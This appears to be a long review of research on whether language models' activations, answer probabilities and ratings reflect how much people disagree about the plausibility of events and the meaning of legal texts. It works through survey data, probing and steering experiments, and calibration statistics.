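Fitting the regression means choosing the constant $b$ and the weights $w$ that minimize the cross-entropy between the predicted and human shares. When there are four answers, each has its own constant and weights, and the regression rescales the results to add up to 1. Lepori and colleagues predict each item with a regression fitted to all the other items in the same survey.

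They treated three rival sets of scores in the same way: the log-probability of the sentence, scores along random directions, and scores along the directions in which a model's activations vary most across ordinary Wikipedia sentences. The following examples from the Goulding survey show the share of people who answered "possible" and the two predictions of that share, with scores from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The last row gives the average distance, which for two answers is the total variation distance.

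| Someone is about to… | People | From the vectors | From sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| clean a road | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| clean a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Average distance from people | | 0.08 | 0.37 |

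The predictions from the vectors fall from hours to days to years, as people's answers do, while those from sentence probability stay near 0.6. Always guessing 0.60, the average of the six human shares, would give an average error of 0.39, and the predictions from sentence probability are almost no more accurate than that.

In these examples, the vectors' advantage comes entirely from the clear cases. On the one statement that splits people, they have the largest error, at 14 percentage points, compared with 10 for sentence probability and 7 for the constant guess. They also imply nearly as much disagreement about five years (entropy 0.56) as about five days (0.63), although people largely agree about five years (0.20) and split over five days (0.69).

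Six hand-picked statements are too few to show which method works best, and Lepori and colleagues also compare the methods across whole surveys. The vectors generally gave the highest correlation between predicted and human shares, the lowest squared error and the highest correlation between predicted and human entropy. The paper plots these results as bars without giving the values. The axis for the entropy correlation ends below 0.8, so even the best method leaves a good part of the variation in disagreement unexplained.

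Of the three measures, the entropy correlation is the most directly relevant to ambiguous plausibility, because clear items alone can produce a fairly high correlation with the human shares.

### What the fit contributes

In the Brown University release, Lepori illustrates the result with statements such as "Someone cleaned the floor with a hat", which some people call impossible and others improbable. He says that where people split 50–50, "the models were assigning roughly 50% probability as well."

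The regression assigned those probabilities after being fitted to human answers. Suppose 100 parents see each of many thermometer readings and say whether the child has a fever. A logistic curve fitted to their answers might turn 37.8 °C into 50 percent and predict new splits very well. The reading contains the information needed to predict how parents divide, but it isn't a probability, and it would be the same if parents had a stricter idea of fever. Likewise, an activation score can predict a 50–50 split without the model representing a probability of one half.

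Part of the match is even guaranteed. At the best fit, a logistic regression with a constant term satisfies

$$\sum_i(\hat p_i-p_i)=0$$

over the items used for fitting, where $p_i$ is the human share for item $i$. The average prediction therefore equals the average human share whatever the scores are, even if they are random numbers. This is the weak kind of calibration that a forecaster achieves by always giving the overall average. The vectors can only improve on this by capturing how the shares vary from item to item, which is what resolution measures.

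A stricter test would fit the regression to one survey and apply it unchanged to another that asks the same question. If the scores had a stable relation to human shares, the predictions should still be accurate on the second survey. Lepori and colleagues fit a new regression for each survey, so their results don't show whether the relation is stable.

Earlier research on truthfulness had a similar problem. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of getting answers from GPT2-XL and GPT-J, both small models for the time. One was to ask the model a question and compare the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. The other was to use a probe, a classifier fitted to the model's activations on questions with known answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on yes-or-no questions from web searches (BoolQ), science exam questions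 (SciQ), and true and false claims written by crowd workers (CREAK).

| | GPT2-XL, asked | GPT2-XL, probe | GPT-J, asked | GPT-J, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| SciQ | 76.1 | 78.8 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| CREAK | 51.1 | 63.5 | 50.4 | 71.0 |

Some researchers had taken such gaps as a sign that models "lie", meaning they represent the truth but output something else. Liu and colleagues found few such cases. On BoolQ and SciQ, the model's answer was right and the probe's wrong nearly as often as the reverse, and the two rarely disagreed when both were confident. Much of the probes' advantage came from questions on which the model was confidently wrong and the probe was unsure. The probes were better calibrated to accuracy, so on uncertain questions they leaned slightly towards the right answer more often.

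The probes had also learned from many labeled examples, while the models had answered without any, and this difference explains much of what looked like hidden knowledge. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on the same kind of examples, its answers beat the original model's probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ.

Lepori and colleagues fit all their baselines to the human answers as well, so their comparison with sentence probability doesn't have this flaw. But they don't compare the vectors with the models' answers to a direct question. Their result therefore doesn't show that activations predict human splits better than a fitted answer probability would.

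### How fair the baselines are

The vectors give three scores per sentence, while sentence probability gives only one. This difference could matter a great deal in the four-category survey, where Lepori and colleagues found that removing any one of the three vectors significantly worsened both the correlation and the squared error. Any single number is therefore at a disadvantage in that survey. In the two surveys with two answers, removing one vector made no significant difference. Having three scores isn't enough by itself, because the random and Wikipedia directions also give three and still did worse than the vectors.

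A bigger problem with the baseline may be that it sums the log-probabilities without correcting for length or word frequency. Their effects largely cancel in a minimal pair but not in a regression over unrelated statements, so averaging over tokens or using SLOR might have made sentence probability a stronger baseline. These corrections probably wouldn't close the whole gap, because sentence probability also didn't separate the three statements about staying awake, which have nearly the same length and wording.

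Leaving out one item at a time can also give an uninformative baseline a negative correlation with the human shares. Suppose three statements have human shares of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the baseline's scores contain no information, so the best prediction for each statement is the average of the other two shares. The predictions are then 0.65, 0.50 and 0.35, which correlate perfectly negatively with the human shares. With hundreds of items, the predictions are nearly identical, but the correlation is still negative because it doesn't depend on the size of the differences. This barely affects the squared error, which is therefore the fairer measure for comparing the vectors with weak baselines.

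The vectors have an unfair advantage in the four-category survey. Lepori and colleagues leave the predicted item out of the regression, but they build the vectors from all the pairs in the same set of sentences, using the researchers' category labels. Each sentence therefore helps define the direction that scores it, which pushes its score towards its intended category. The effect may be small with 70 opening phrases, but the Goulding survey avoids it and is the cleaner test.

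### Which items divide people

A readout could also predict disagreement from an event's category alone. In the four-category survey, answers matched the intended category most often for the probable events and least often for the improbable ones. Suppose a readout identified only each event's category and always predicted the average split of answers for that category. It would correctly predict more disagreement about baking a cake in an airfryer than in an oven, and its entropy would correlate with people's entropy across the whole survey. But it could not predict whether people disagree more about baking a cake in an airfryer or chilling a drink with snow, because both events are in the improbable category.

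Lepori and colleagues don't include a baseline that predicts from the category label alone, or report correlations within a category. Either would help show whether the vectors identify the divisive events or just the divisive category. They report that the entropy correlation depended most on the probable–improbable vector, which fits both explanations because that vector separates the category with the least disagreement from the one with the most.

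Noise in the surveys, by contrast, makes a good readout look worse. Lepori and colleagues kept statements that as few as four people had classified. With four people, the share can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent, and if the population is evenly divided, one in eight such groups will be unanimous on average. They don't say how many statements were classified by only four people or slightly more. The Goulding examples seem to have had more respondents. The smallest group that could have produced all the rounded shares in the table is 38 people, 20 of whom would have answered "possible" for five days. Even with 38 people, that share of 0.53 would have a standard error of 8 percentage points, and the vectors' prediction of 0.67 would be within two standard errors of it.

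Lepori and colleagues don't give a human baseline, which would show how much of the remaining error is noise. Hu and colleagues calculated one for a related task, in which people ranked 15 impossible events by how likely they were to happen, from lifting a box using foam (the most likely, on average) to taking a vacation to the sun. When they split the 83 participants into random halves, the average ranks from the two halves correlated at 0.91. The correlation was 0.79 for 15 inconceivable events ranked by 66 participants, and only 0.16 for strings of made-up words such as "gognthing a trylse using a shrorfe".

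People therefore agree on differences in likelihood even among events that nearly all of them call impossible or nonsense. The 0-to-100 slider was too coarse to show these differences, but a readout whose scores vary within these categories may be detecting them. Lepori and colleagues test this on 12 ranked sentences from the same paper. Three of them are sensible, such as one about a boy who enjoys a podcast, so a readout could do fairly well on the full set just by separating sense from nonsense.

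### What the directions measure

Lepori and colleagues also compared scores along the three vectors with people's other ratings. Scores from the probable–improbable vector correlated well with ratings of how likely the event is and less well with the other ratings. Scores from the improbable–impossible vector correlated with several ratings, including how likely the event is, how easy the sentence is to picture, whether it makes sense and whether it is grammatical. This vector should matter most for the five-day statement, but it is the hardest of the three to interpret.

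Scores from the impossible–inconceivable vector correlated with how easily people can picture a sentence and how much it makes them think of physical objects and places. Lepori and colleagues suggest that people may use imagination to tell the impossible from the inconceivable. A simpler explanation is that the vector detects whether the last noun is abstract, because the researchers made the inconceivable sentences by ending them with abstract nouns. A freezer is easier to picture than a sigh, regardless of the rest of the sentence. The vectors for the other pairings with inconceivable sentences also worked on sentences in which laptops buy teachers, where the last noun is concrete. This counts against the simpler explanation for those vectors, but nobody has tested the impossible–inconceivable vector in this way.

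### Whether models use the directions

Activations can contain information that has no effect on what a model writes. To check for an effect, Lepori and colleagues added multiples of the vectors to the activations while a model was writing, a technique called steering. They gave Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion the beginnings of 30 new sentences, and pushed the activations from probable towards each of the other three categories. Each model wrote five short endings per sentence. For "Someone fed the child with a", Gemma wrote:

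- without steering: "spoon", "bottle of milk", "knife", "syringe" and "glass of water"
- towards impossible: "new song", "baby", "song", "video game" and "snake"
- towards inconceivable: "smile", "child", "good thing", "team" and "different kind of child"

Other attempts at steering failed. Steering Llama towards inconceivable completions made it end "Someone hit the ball with a" with "hammer", "bat" and "club", all of which are conceivable. Steering Gemma towards impossible completions produced sentences in which someone measures furniture with a laser or a camera, both of which are possible.

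Lepori and colleagues also measured how improbable the endings were according to the same model without steering. For both models, the endings generally became less probable as the steering went from none to improbable, impossible and then inconceivable. They call the evidence preliminary, and the measure is weak. Almost any large change to the activations makes a model write text to which it would otherwise assign low probability, and the test has no comparison with random vectors of the same length. The vector from probable to inconceivable may be longer than the one from probable to improbable, and so disturb the model more. The measure also doesn't separate improbable text from text about an implausible event, and that distinction was the reason for looking inside the models. Ratings of the endings by people would have been more convincing.

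The endings about songs and smiles suggest that the directions affect what a model writes about, but they don't show whether a model uses the same directions when it judges plausibility. A tester could check this by asking a model whether someone can stay awake for five days, pushing the activations along the improbable–impossible direction, and seeing whether the answer changes while answers to unrelated questions stay the same.

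*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) computes difference vectors for plausibility and for logical validity in a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters. Adding either vector at a late layer strongly changed the model's judgments, but adding it at an early layer had almost no effect. Plausibility judgments in this model therefore respond to a single direction. However, the two vectors work at similar layers and seem to point partly in the same direction, so adding one may also change judgments about the other property.

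The overlap may be wider still. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025) had the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 support or oppose 175 statements about values and found the direction in which its activations varied most. Shifting the activations along this direction changed the model's ratings of those statements and its judgments of whether headlines were positive. It also changed choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana". The steering test by Lepori and colleagues lacks such a control. For true and false statements about alphabetical order, scores along this direction correlated at 0.995 with scores along a direction made to distinguish true from false.

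Lu and colleagues also found that the push changed the reasons the model gave. For example, the model defended the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet by writing that "i" comes before "h". Lu and colleagues report a similar direction in eight models. A readout taken while a model is answering a question may therefore measure general agreement more than plausibility. Lepori and colleagues take their readouts from bare statements, which avoids this problem but doesn't directly measure what the model would answer.

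### Newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the regression on human shares with a model above 13 billion parameters, although developers have released the weights of far larger ones. The closest follow-up from 2026, *When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026), uses a small model and no survey. Lee had the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 classify 85 statements as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. The statements were based on 17 philosophical puzzles, including square circles and the barber who shaves everyone who doesn't shave himself.

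The model chose the intended label 55 percent of the time and labeled 58 of the 85 statements paradoxes, including 8 of the 17 coherent ones. When Lee merged the three kinds of incoherence into one, the model's answers had a balanced accuracy of 0.67, where 0.50 is chance. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates for coherent and incoherent statements, so the larger group doesn't dominate. On puzzles left out of the fitting, a probe on the activations just before the answer reached 0.79 at the best layer. Probes given only the length or the words of the statement scored between 0.49 and 0.54.

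The activations contained information about coherence that the model's answers didn't fully reflect. As in the work on truthfulness, though, the probe, unlike the model, had learned from labels. Lee also notes that every coherent statement was a control written to accompany a puzzle, so the probe may have picked up other differences between puzzles and controls. Lee fitted another probe to the model's own verdicts instead of the intended labels. It reached 0.92, but that figure is unstable because the model had called only 12 of the 85 statements coherent.

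## Experiments that treat yes-or-no probabilities as shares of a population

Testers can compare a model's probability of "yes" directly with a survey result, such as the 53 percent of adults who said someone can stay awake for five days, without first fitting it to human answers as they must with sentence probabilities and activations. This comparison only makes sense if the probability behaves like a share of people, which two studies with large surveys help to check.

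### Everyday statements

Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, tested 35 models on 4,407 short statements. A group of 2,046 people, nearly all of them in the United States, had judged the same statements in 2022. Each person saw 50 statements chosen at random, so about 23 people judged each one. People said whether they agreed with each statement and whether they thought most other people would.

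The statements range from "A ball is round" to aphorisms and claims from campaign emails. Raters classified 1,602 of them as facts and 2,805 as opinions, so agreement often measures something other than plausibility. For example, someone can disagree with "We should sign up for the mailing list" without judging any event unlikely.

Nguyen and colleagues asked the models the two questions in separate chats and told them to start each answer with "yes" or "no". For the open models and for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they took the probabilities of the two words and rescaled them to add up to 1. For Claude 3, Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral-Large and GPT-5, they asked each question 23 to 50 times and counted the replies.

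### From a probability to a simulated population

Nguyen and colleagues treat each reply a model might give as the answer of one member of an imaginary population, so a "yes" probability of 0.90 means that 90 percent of the population agrees with the statement. They reason that the more often people endorsed a statement in the training text, the more likely a model should be to accept it. But they acknowledge that no theory guarantees this, and that the support comes from other studies in which models approximated public opinion.

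At best, this method gives the right share of people who accept each single statement. It does not simulate individuals who respond to several statements, so it cannot be used to estimate how many people accept two together. Suppose half of all people accept one statement about ghosts and the same half accept another, so half accept both. Replies drawn in separate chats are independent, so pairing them at random would give a simulated population in which only a quarter accept both.

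Nguyen and colleagues don't mainly compare the shares themselves. They compute a score for how far each statement counts as common sense in a population. If a share $d$ of people agree with a statement, its consensus is

$$c=2\,|d-0.5|$$

which is 0 when people split evenly and 1 when they all give the same answer. Awareness, $a$, is the share of people who correctly predict what the majority thinks. The score is the geometric mean of the two, $m=\sqrt{c\times a}$. For "Experience is imperative to run a country", 19 of 22 people agreed and 21 of them thought most others would:

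| | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | 86 percent | 95 percent |
| Think most others would agree | 95 percent | 40 percent |
| Consensus | 73 percent | 90 percent |
| Awareness | 95 percent | 40 percent |
| Commonsense score | 83 percent | 60 percent |

GPT-3.5 is only 9 points off on the share who agree, but its score is 23 points too low because of its answer about other people.

Matching people on this score is therefore different from being calibrated to human disagreement. A model that gave the right share, 86 percent, but kept GPT-3.5's answer to the second question would score 54 percent instead of 83. A model whose simulated population rejected the statement, with 14 percent agreeing and 5 percent expecting others to agree, would score 83 percent, the same as people, because the score measures unanimity in either direction.

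### How closely the scores match

Most of the models agreed with the human majority fairly often. Nguyen and colleagues took each model's more probable answer and graded the model as they would a single participant, by how often it agreed with the majority and how often it predicted the majority correctly. The models averaged 72 percent, while the median person scored 79 percent. Mixtral-8x22B, an open model from the French company Mistral, did best with 82 percent, and it outscored 64.5 percent of participants when compared with each on the statements that person had judged. Twenty-five of the 35 models ranked below the median person. People have a small advantage in this comparison because their own votes help decide the majority, but the results held up under an alternative calculation meant to address this.

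The models were much worse at matching the size of a majority than at agreeing with it. The table gives the correlation, across statements, between the score in the simulated population and the score among people.

| Model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Falcon-180B | 0.43 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.37 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.33 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | −0.06 |

Falcon-180B had the highest correlation, and five models had no statistically significant correlation. Correlation rose with model size within the Falcon family, but among OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models it fell from the oldest to the newest.

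As a human baseline, Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly split the participants into random halves and correlated the scores from the two halves, which gave 0.60 on average. That makes 0.43 look respectable. But each half has only 11 or 12 people per statement, whereas the models face the scores from all 23, which are less noisy. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how well the scores from the full sample would correlate with those from a second sample of the same size:

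$$r_{\text{full}}=\frac{2\,r_{\text{half}}}{1+r_{\text{half}}}=\frac{1.20}{1.60}=0.75$$

The reliability of the scores, 0.75, is also the share of their variance that doesn't depend on who happened to answer. A perfect predictor would explain only that share, so its correlation with the scores would be √0.75, or about 0.87. Falcon-180B's correlation is half of that, so the gap between models and people is wider than a comparison with 0.60 suggests.

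Nguyen and colleagues also combined the scores from all 35 models in one regression, which explained 36 percent of the variance in people's scores on statements not used to fit it. That is a little under half of the variance that any predictor could explain. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the regression predicts people's scores about as well as a survey of seven people would, and Falcon-180B alone does about as well as a survey of two or three.

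These equivalents are rough because the formula is meant for averages, and consensus isn't an average. If a population is evenly divided on a statement, 23 people drawn from it will still lean one way by chance, producing an average consensus of 0.17. A model that correctly gave a probability of 0.5 would have a consensus of 0. The correction therefore gives a reasonable but inexact estimate of the ceiling.

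A model's scores can also correlate well with people's and still be far from them. Falcon-40B has one of the higher correlations in the table, but its scores differed from people's by 53 points on average, the most of any model. Google's Flan-T5-XXL, from 2022, was the closest, with an average difference of 21 points. Its differences between kinds of statement were also close to people's. People's scores were 9 points higher for facts than for opinions, and higher for literal statements than for figures of speech. Gemini Pro 1.0 instead scored figures of speech 4 points higher than literal statements.

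### Answer probabilities against human shares

In the study's supplement, Nguyen and colleagues sort the statements into ten intervals by the percentage of people who agreed, and plot how several models' "yes" probabilities are distributed within each interval. These plots come much closer to measuring calibration to human disagreement than the commonsense score does, because they leave out awareness and keep acceptance and rejection separate.

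The correlation between the two quantities is statistically significant for every model plotted, but with 4,407 statements even a correlation of 0.05 would be significant. The spread of the probabilities is more informative. Many statements split people nearly in half, while most models' probabilities lie close to 0 or 1. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that these extreme probabilities come from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

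The plots show the whole distribution, not just its average. This matters because errors in opposite directions within an interval can cancel out in the average, as they can in expected calibration error.

Nguyen and colleagues made similar plots for the second question, whether most people would agree. Extreme probabilities are harder to fault there, because a perfect forecaster would be certain that most people agree with a statement even if only 60 percent do. Its probabilities would jump from 0 to 1 where agreement passes 50 percent. The models gave the same answer to both questions about 90 percent of the time, and the exceptions were mostly aphorisms. For example, Claude 3 Opus disagreed with "Eighty percent of success is showing up" but predicted that most people would agree, and 12 of 21 people did.

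### Insurance disputes

American judges often interpret a contract or statute by asking how ordinary speakers would understand its words. In 2024, Judge Kevin Newsom described asking language models whether installing a trampoline in a garden counts as "landscaping", reasoning that because the models are trained on so much text, their answers reflect how people use words. If that is right, their answers should be similar to those people give in a survey.

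Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Not ready for the bench*, tested this with 138 insurance scenarios from an earlier survey. In one, a policy covers water damage from an "internal source, such as a burst pipe or faulty appliance". An artist fills her upstairs bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her floor and walls. The survey had asked 1,338 native English speakers, about 30 per scenario, whether the policyholder was covered, and they could answer "yes", "no" or "can't decide". Much as in natural language inference, the task is to judge whether a conclusion is plausible given a premise, and people often disagree.

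The 15 models were GPT-4, the much older GPT-2, and open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2, Ministral and Gemma families with up to 70 billion parameters. Purushothama and colleagues didn't assume that a probability equals a share of people. They took the difference between the model's probabilities for "covered" and "not covered", $\Delta$, and fitted a straight line from it to the share of people who answered "covered". If the two probabilities add up to 1 and match the human shares exactly, the line is

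$$\text{share}=0.5\,\Delta+0.5$$

They repeated this for nine wordings of the question. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026), a longer version of the study, reports that GPT-4 with its best wording explained 60 percent of the variance in the human shares, a correlation of 0.77. The instruction-tuned Llama with 70 billion parameters explained 52 percent with its best wording, and no other model got above 27 percent. These figures somewhat overstate how well the models match people, because they come from the wording that happened to work best for each model. Noise in a survey of this size, however, lowers the figures.

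The correlation of 0.77 is far above the 0.43 for everyday statements, but the first concerns the share of people who give an answer, while the second concerns a score for unanimity. A high correlation is also compatible with poor calibration, as with GPT-4. Its line has a slope of 0.26 and crosses 50 percent at $\Delta=-0.25$. The line predicts that about 83 percent of people said "covered" when GPT-4 put all its probability on that answer, and that about 31 percent did when it put all its probability on "not covered". GPT-4's probabilities ran the full range from 0 to 1, so reading them as shares would greatly exaggerate how much people agree.

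The fit also allows large errors on single scenarios. In the leaking paint scenario, GPT-4's probability for "covered" was 0.85 higher than for "not covered", but only 17 percent of people thought the policy applied. Across all scenarios, the fitted line predicted the majority's answer 83 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for always guessing "covered".

### The same question in other words

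The nine wordings ask for the same judgment. Some swap the order of the answers, some add "not", and some ask whether the model agrees or disagrees with a statement. The table shows the results for the instruction-tuned Llama with 70 billion parameters. The middle column gives the percentage of the 138 scenarios in which "covered" was the more probable verdict. The last column, derived from the middle one, gives the percentage in which the model favored the word "no".

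| Question about the policyholder | Verdict "covered" | Reply "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Covered, yes or no? | 43 | 57 |
| Covered, no or yes? | 45 | 55 |
| Not covered, yes or no? | 87 | 87 |
| Agree that he is covered? | 1 | 99 |
| Agree that he is not covered? | 47 | 47 |
| Disagree that he is covered? | 93 | 93 |
| Disagree that he is not covered? | 8 | 92 |
| A. covered, or B. not covered? | 32 | – |
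| A. not covered, or B. covered? | 34 | – |

The model favored the policyholder in almost none of the cases or nearly all of them, depending on the wording. A majority of people favored the policyholder in 61 percent of cases. The last column shows that with four of the wordings, the model favored "no" in at least 87 percent of the scenarios, whatever "no" meant. This suggests that its verdicts depended more on a bias toward that word than on the contract.

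Swapping the order of the two lettered answers hardly changed this model's totals, but it cut the base version's rate of "covered" verdicts from 83 percent to 4 percent.

Across all the models and scenarios, only 9 of the 2,070 sets of nine answers gave the same verdict for every wording. Unanimity is a strict standard, since one confusing question is enough to break it, and a question such as whether one disagrees that someone is not covered confuses people too. GPT-4 does better on a looser standard, giving the same verdict for at least eight of the nine wordings in 68 of the 138 scenarios, and for at least seven in 125. But even without the four wordings that most often produced a different answer from the rest, the models were unanimous in only a third of cases. Survey respondents didn't see all nine wordings, so it's unclear how much more consistent they would have been.

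In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), Jonathan Choi had tested 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes and found that models' answers varied considerably with the wording. A language model wrote those paraphrases, and Purushothama and colleagues point out that some changed more than the phrasing. Their own nine versions leave the scenario unchanged, so their result is harder to attribute to changes in meaning.

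This also matters for the everyday statements, because Nguyen and colleagues used a single wording for each question in their main test, and "yes" always meant agreement. A model's lean towards "yes" or "no" would therefore raise or lower its shares on all 4,407 statements. Asking about each statement and its negation, and averaging the two, would cancel some of that lean, but would not help if the model changed its verdict for other reasons.

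### Newer models and more favorable results

The models in the study of everyday statements came out between October 2022 and August 2025. The newest, GPT-5, is the only reasoning model. The insurance study has no reasoning models. It uses mostly base and lightly trained models because Newsom's argument rests on the amount of text in a model's training data.

Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider followed it up in *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), which collected new human answers to similar scenarios and tested GPT-5 with and without reasoning. Purushothama and colleagues report that GPT-5 with reasoning was fairly steady when the wording changed, but still didn't match people's answers well. A model can therefore become more stable without agreeing better with people. If testers read a model's answers as shares of a population, one that gives the same verdict every time may even be a worse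 guide when people are divided.

Waldon and colleagues, who wrote the insurance scenarios, had already reported in their original 2023 survey that InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, overestimated how much people agree about them. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt reduced the overestimate.

Models look better when the task is only to name the majority's answer. In Martínez (2025), *Traditional and Computational Canons*, GPT-4 gave the majority lay answer on 78 percent of items from real court cases, and on 83 percent of those where laypeople had a clear majority. Martínez finds that leading models predict how people read a text about as well as judges do, though no better. That comparison is sensible if the alternative to a model is a judge's intuition, but it provides little information about items on which people are split, where naming the majority is least informative.

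Kruse (2026) reports a much closer match. He had GPT-4o simulate the 2,835 participants in a 2020 survey about the meaning of "vehicle", using realistic demographic profiles, rather than reading shares from one answer probability. The simulated and real answers did not differ statistically significantly (p = 0.915). This is the best result for simulated populations in legal interpretation, but it concerns a single word, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't establish that the two distributions are the same. The survey also predates GPT-4o by four years, so the model's training data may have included reports of its results, a concern Kruse discusses.

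Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco ran a broader test in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (September 2026). They asked 26 models from six companies for reasonable quantities in 25 legal situations, such as how many weeks late a building project may be. About 250 people answered the same questions, and each model answered each question 20 times. The answers were numbers, so the comparison didn't require converting a probability of "yes" into a share of people. Most of the models' answers fell within the range of people's, but they varied much less, and on some questions models treated a matter of judgment as a fixed rule. Patel and colleagues removed extreme answers from both groups before comparing them. They note that people's answers are naturally more spread out, so the trimming should, if anything, have made the two groups look more alike.

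## Experiments that ask models for plausibility ratings

Like Patel and colleagues, Kamath and colleagues asked both people and models for numbers. People and eight leading reasoning models rated the plausibility of the same items from 0 to 100. The models mostly agreed with people about events people found very likely or very unlikely, but agreed less about the events in between, where people disagree with each other most.

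### How people rated everyday effects

Kamath and colleagues built their dataset, ProbCOPA, from the Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA), a 2011 collection of 1,000 short puzzles. In one puzzle, the premise is that a drought occurred in a region, and the solver chooses whether it is more plausible that the crops perished or that the water became contaminated. Both options are supposed to be at least slightly plausible. They picked 105 puzzles about effects at random and split each into two premise-hypothesis pairs, for 210 items. They left out puzzles about causes because people's estimates of how likely a cause is are harder to interpret.

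Kamath and colleagues recruited 328 native English speakers, who each rated up to 30 items with a slider. A guide labeled parts of the scale, such as "unlikely" for 16 to 34 and "totally even chance" for 50. Participants began with five practice examples and had to correct any rating outside the accepted range. Removing people who failed more than one attention check left 25 to 30 ratings per item. Unlike Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, Kamath and colleagues didn't rescale each person's ratings. They argue that someone who never goes above 95 may really think that none of the effects is certain.

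Across all items, the ratings bunched at the low end, the middle and the high end of the scale, with many in between. The ratings of any one item nearly always formed a single cluster. A statistical test for multiple peaks found no second peak in any of the 210 items, whereas Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found a sizable second group in 20 percent of their pairs.

The test may have missed some splits, however. At the 5 percent level that Kamath and colleagues used, it should wrongly find a second peak in about ten of 210 single-cluster items. That it found none suggests the test is too strict, and with about 28 ratings per item it could easily miss a small second group. The guide and practice examples may also have removed disagreements about what "likely" means, which cause some of the splits in other datasets.

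People agreed most about items near the ends of the scale and least about those in the middle. This is partly due to the limits of the scale, since ratings with a median of 3 can't spread far below it. But those limits don't explain why there was no item that people closely agreed was of medium likelihood. People also took longer over items they disagreed about more (rank correlation 0.31). Kamath and colleagues take this as a sign that the disagreement comes from difficult items rather than carelessness.

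### How the models rated them

The models were Gemini 3, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.6. Kamath and colleagues gave them the same verbal guide to the scale and collected 30 ratings per item from each model at its default temperature.

The models rarely gave ratings in the middle of the scale. GPT-5 did so most often, but still seldom rated an effect close to 50. Model and human median ratings were similar for very likely and very unlikely effects, but much less similar for the rest. When new participants rated 30 of the items, their medians matched the original ones across the whole scale, so the human medians in the middle were not just noise.

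The models' ratings also varied less than people's. Gemini 3's 30 ratings of each item were less spread out than people's on all 210 items, and the other models' ratings were almost never more spread out.

Kamath and colleagues plot the Wasserstein distances, which measure how many points the ratings would have to move on average to make two sets match, but don't report the values. In the plots, each model is much further from people than the two groups of people are from each other. The distances are largest for items with median ratings in the middle of the scale.

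The larger distances in the middle would appear even if the models' typical ratings were right. Suppose people's ratings of an item form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, and a model gives the human median every time. The Wasserstein distance is then the average distance of people's ratings from their median, which is 16 points. Two groups of 30 people would be only about 7 points apart. For an item near the end of the scale, where people's standard deviation might be 5, the model would be only 4 points away. The medians are therefore better evidence than the distances that a model's typical ratings are wrong.

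### Attempts to widen the spread

Kamath and colleagues tried several ways to get more varied ratings from the models, mostly on the 30 items that new people had rated. Raising the temperature increased the variation and brought some models closer to people, but many responses became endless strings of random tokens before the variation reached the human level.

They also gave the model a different persona for each of its 30 ratings. Some personas were demographic, such as a 23-year-old barista in Ottawa who is saving up to go backpacking, and others described a personality. The personas sometimes widened the spread of ratings slightly. Increasing the reasoning effort didn't significantly change the median rating of any item. Pooling the ratings of all the models helped more, but the pooled ratings still differed more from people's ratings than a second group of people's ratings did.

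Claude Opus 4.6's ratings hardly varied. On a typical item, it gave the same rating all 30 times at every reasoning setting. At the low and medium settings, its output was always ten tokens long and included no reasoning summary. At the high setting, about 20 percent of responses included one. Kamath and colleagues suspect that the model, which adjusts how much it reasons, treated most of the questions as too simple to need reasoning. They left these results out of their main analysis because they couldn't tell how to interpret them.

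We can still learn about the model's probabilities from 30 identical answers. If the model had given some other number a 10 percent probability, it would produce 30 identical answers only about 4 percent of the time. It probably put nearly all of its probability on a single number for most items.

### Spread between people and spread between samples

The 25 to 30 human ratings of an item come from different people, while a model's 30 ratings all come from the same system. The variance of a group's ratings has two parts:

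$$\sigma^2_{\text{group}}=\sigma^2_{\text{between people}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within a person}}$$

Within-person variation is how much someone's rating would vary if they could answer the same question many times without remembering earlier answers. Repeated samples from a model are most like this kind of variation. Suppose five people put the chance of bad traffic after an accident at 35, 45, 55, 65 and 75 percent, and each person's rating would vary with a standard deviation of 3 points. The group's standard deviation is then about 14.5. If a model's ratings have a standard deviation of 3 points around 55, they are as steady as each person's but much too narrow by Kamath and colleagues' comparison.

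The second round used new participants instead of the original ones, so the data don't show how much each person's ratings vary between rounds. The models' ratings may therefore be no steadier than an individual's.

A narrow spread of ratings also doesn't mean that a model is overconfident about the event. A rating of 50 every time expresses as much uncertainty about the traffic as the scale allows.

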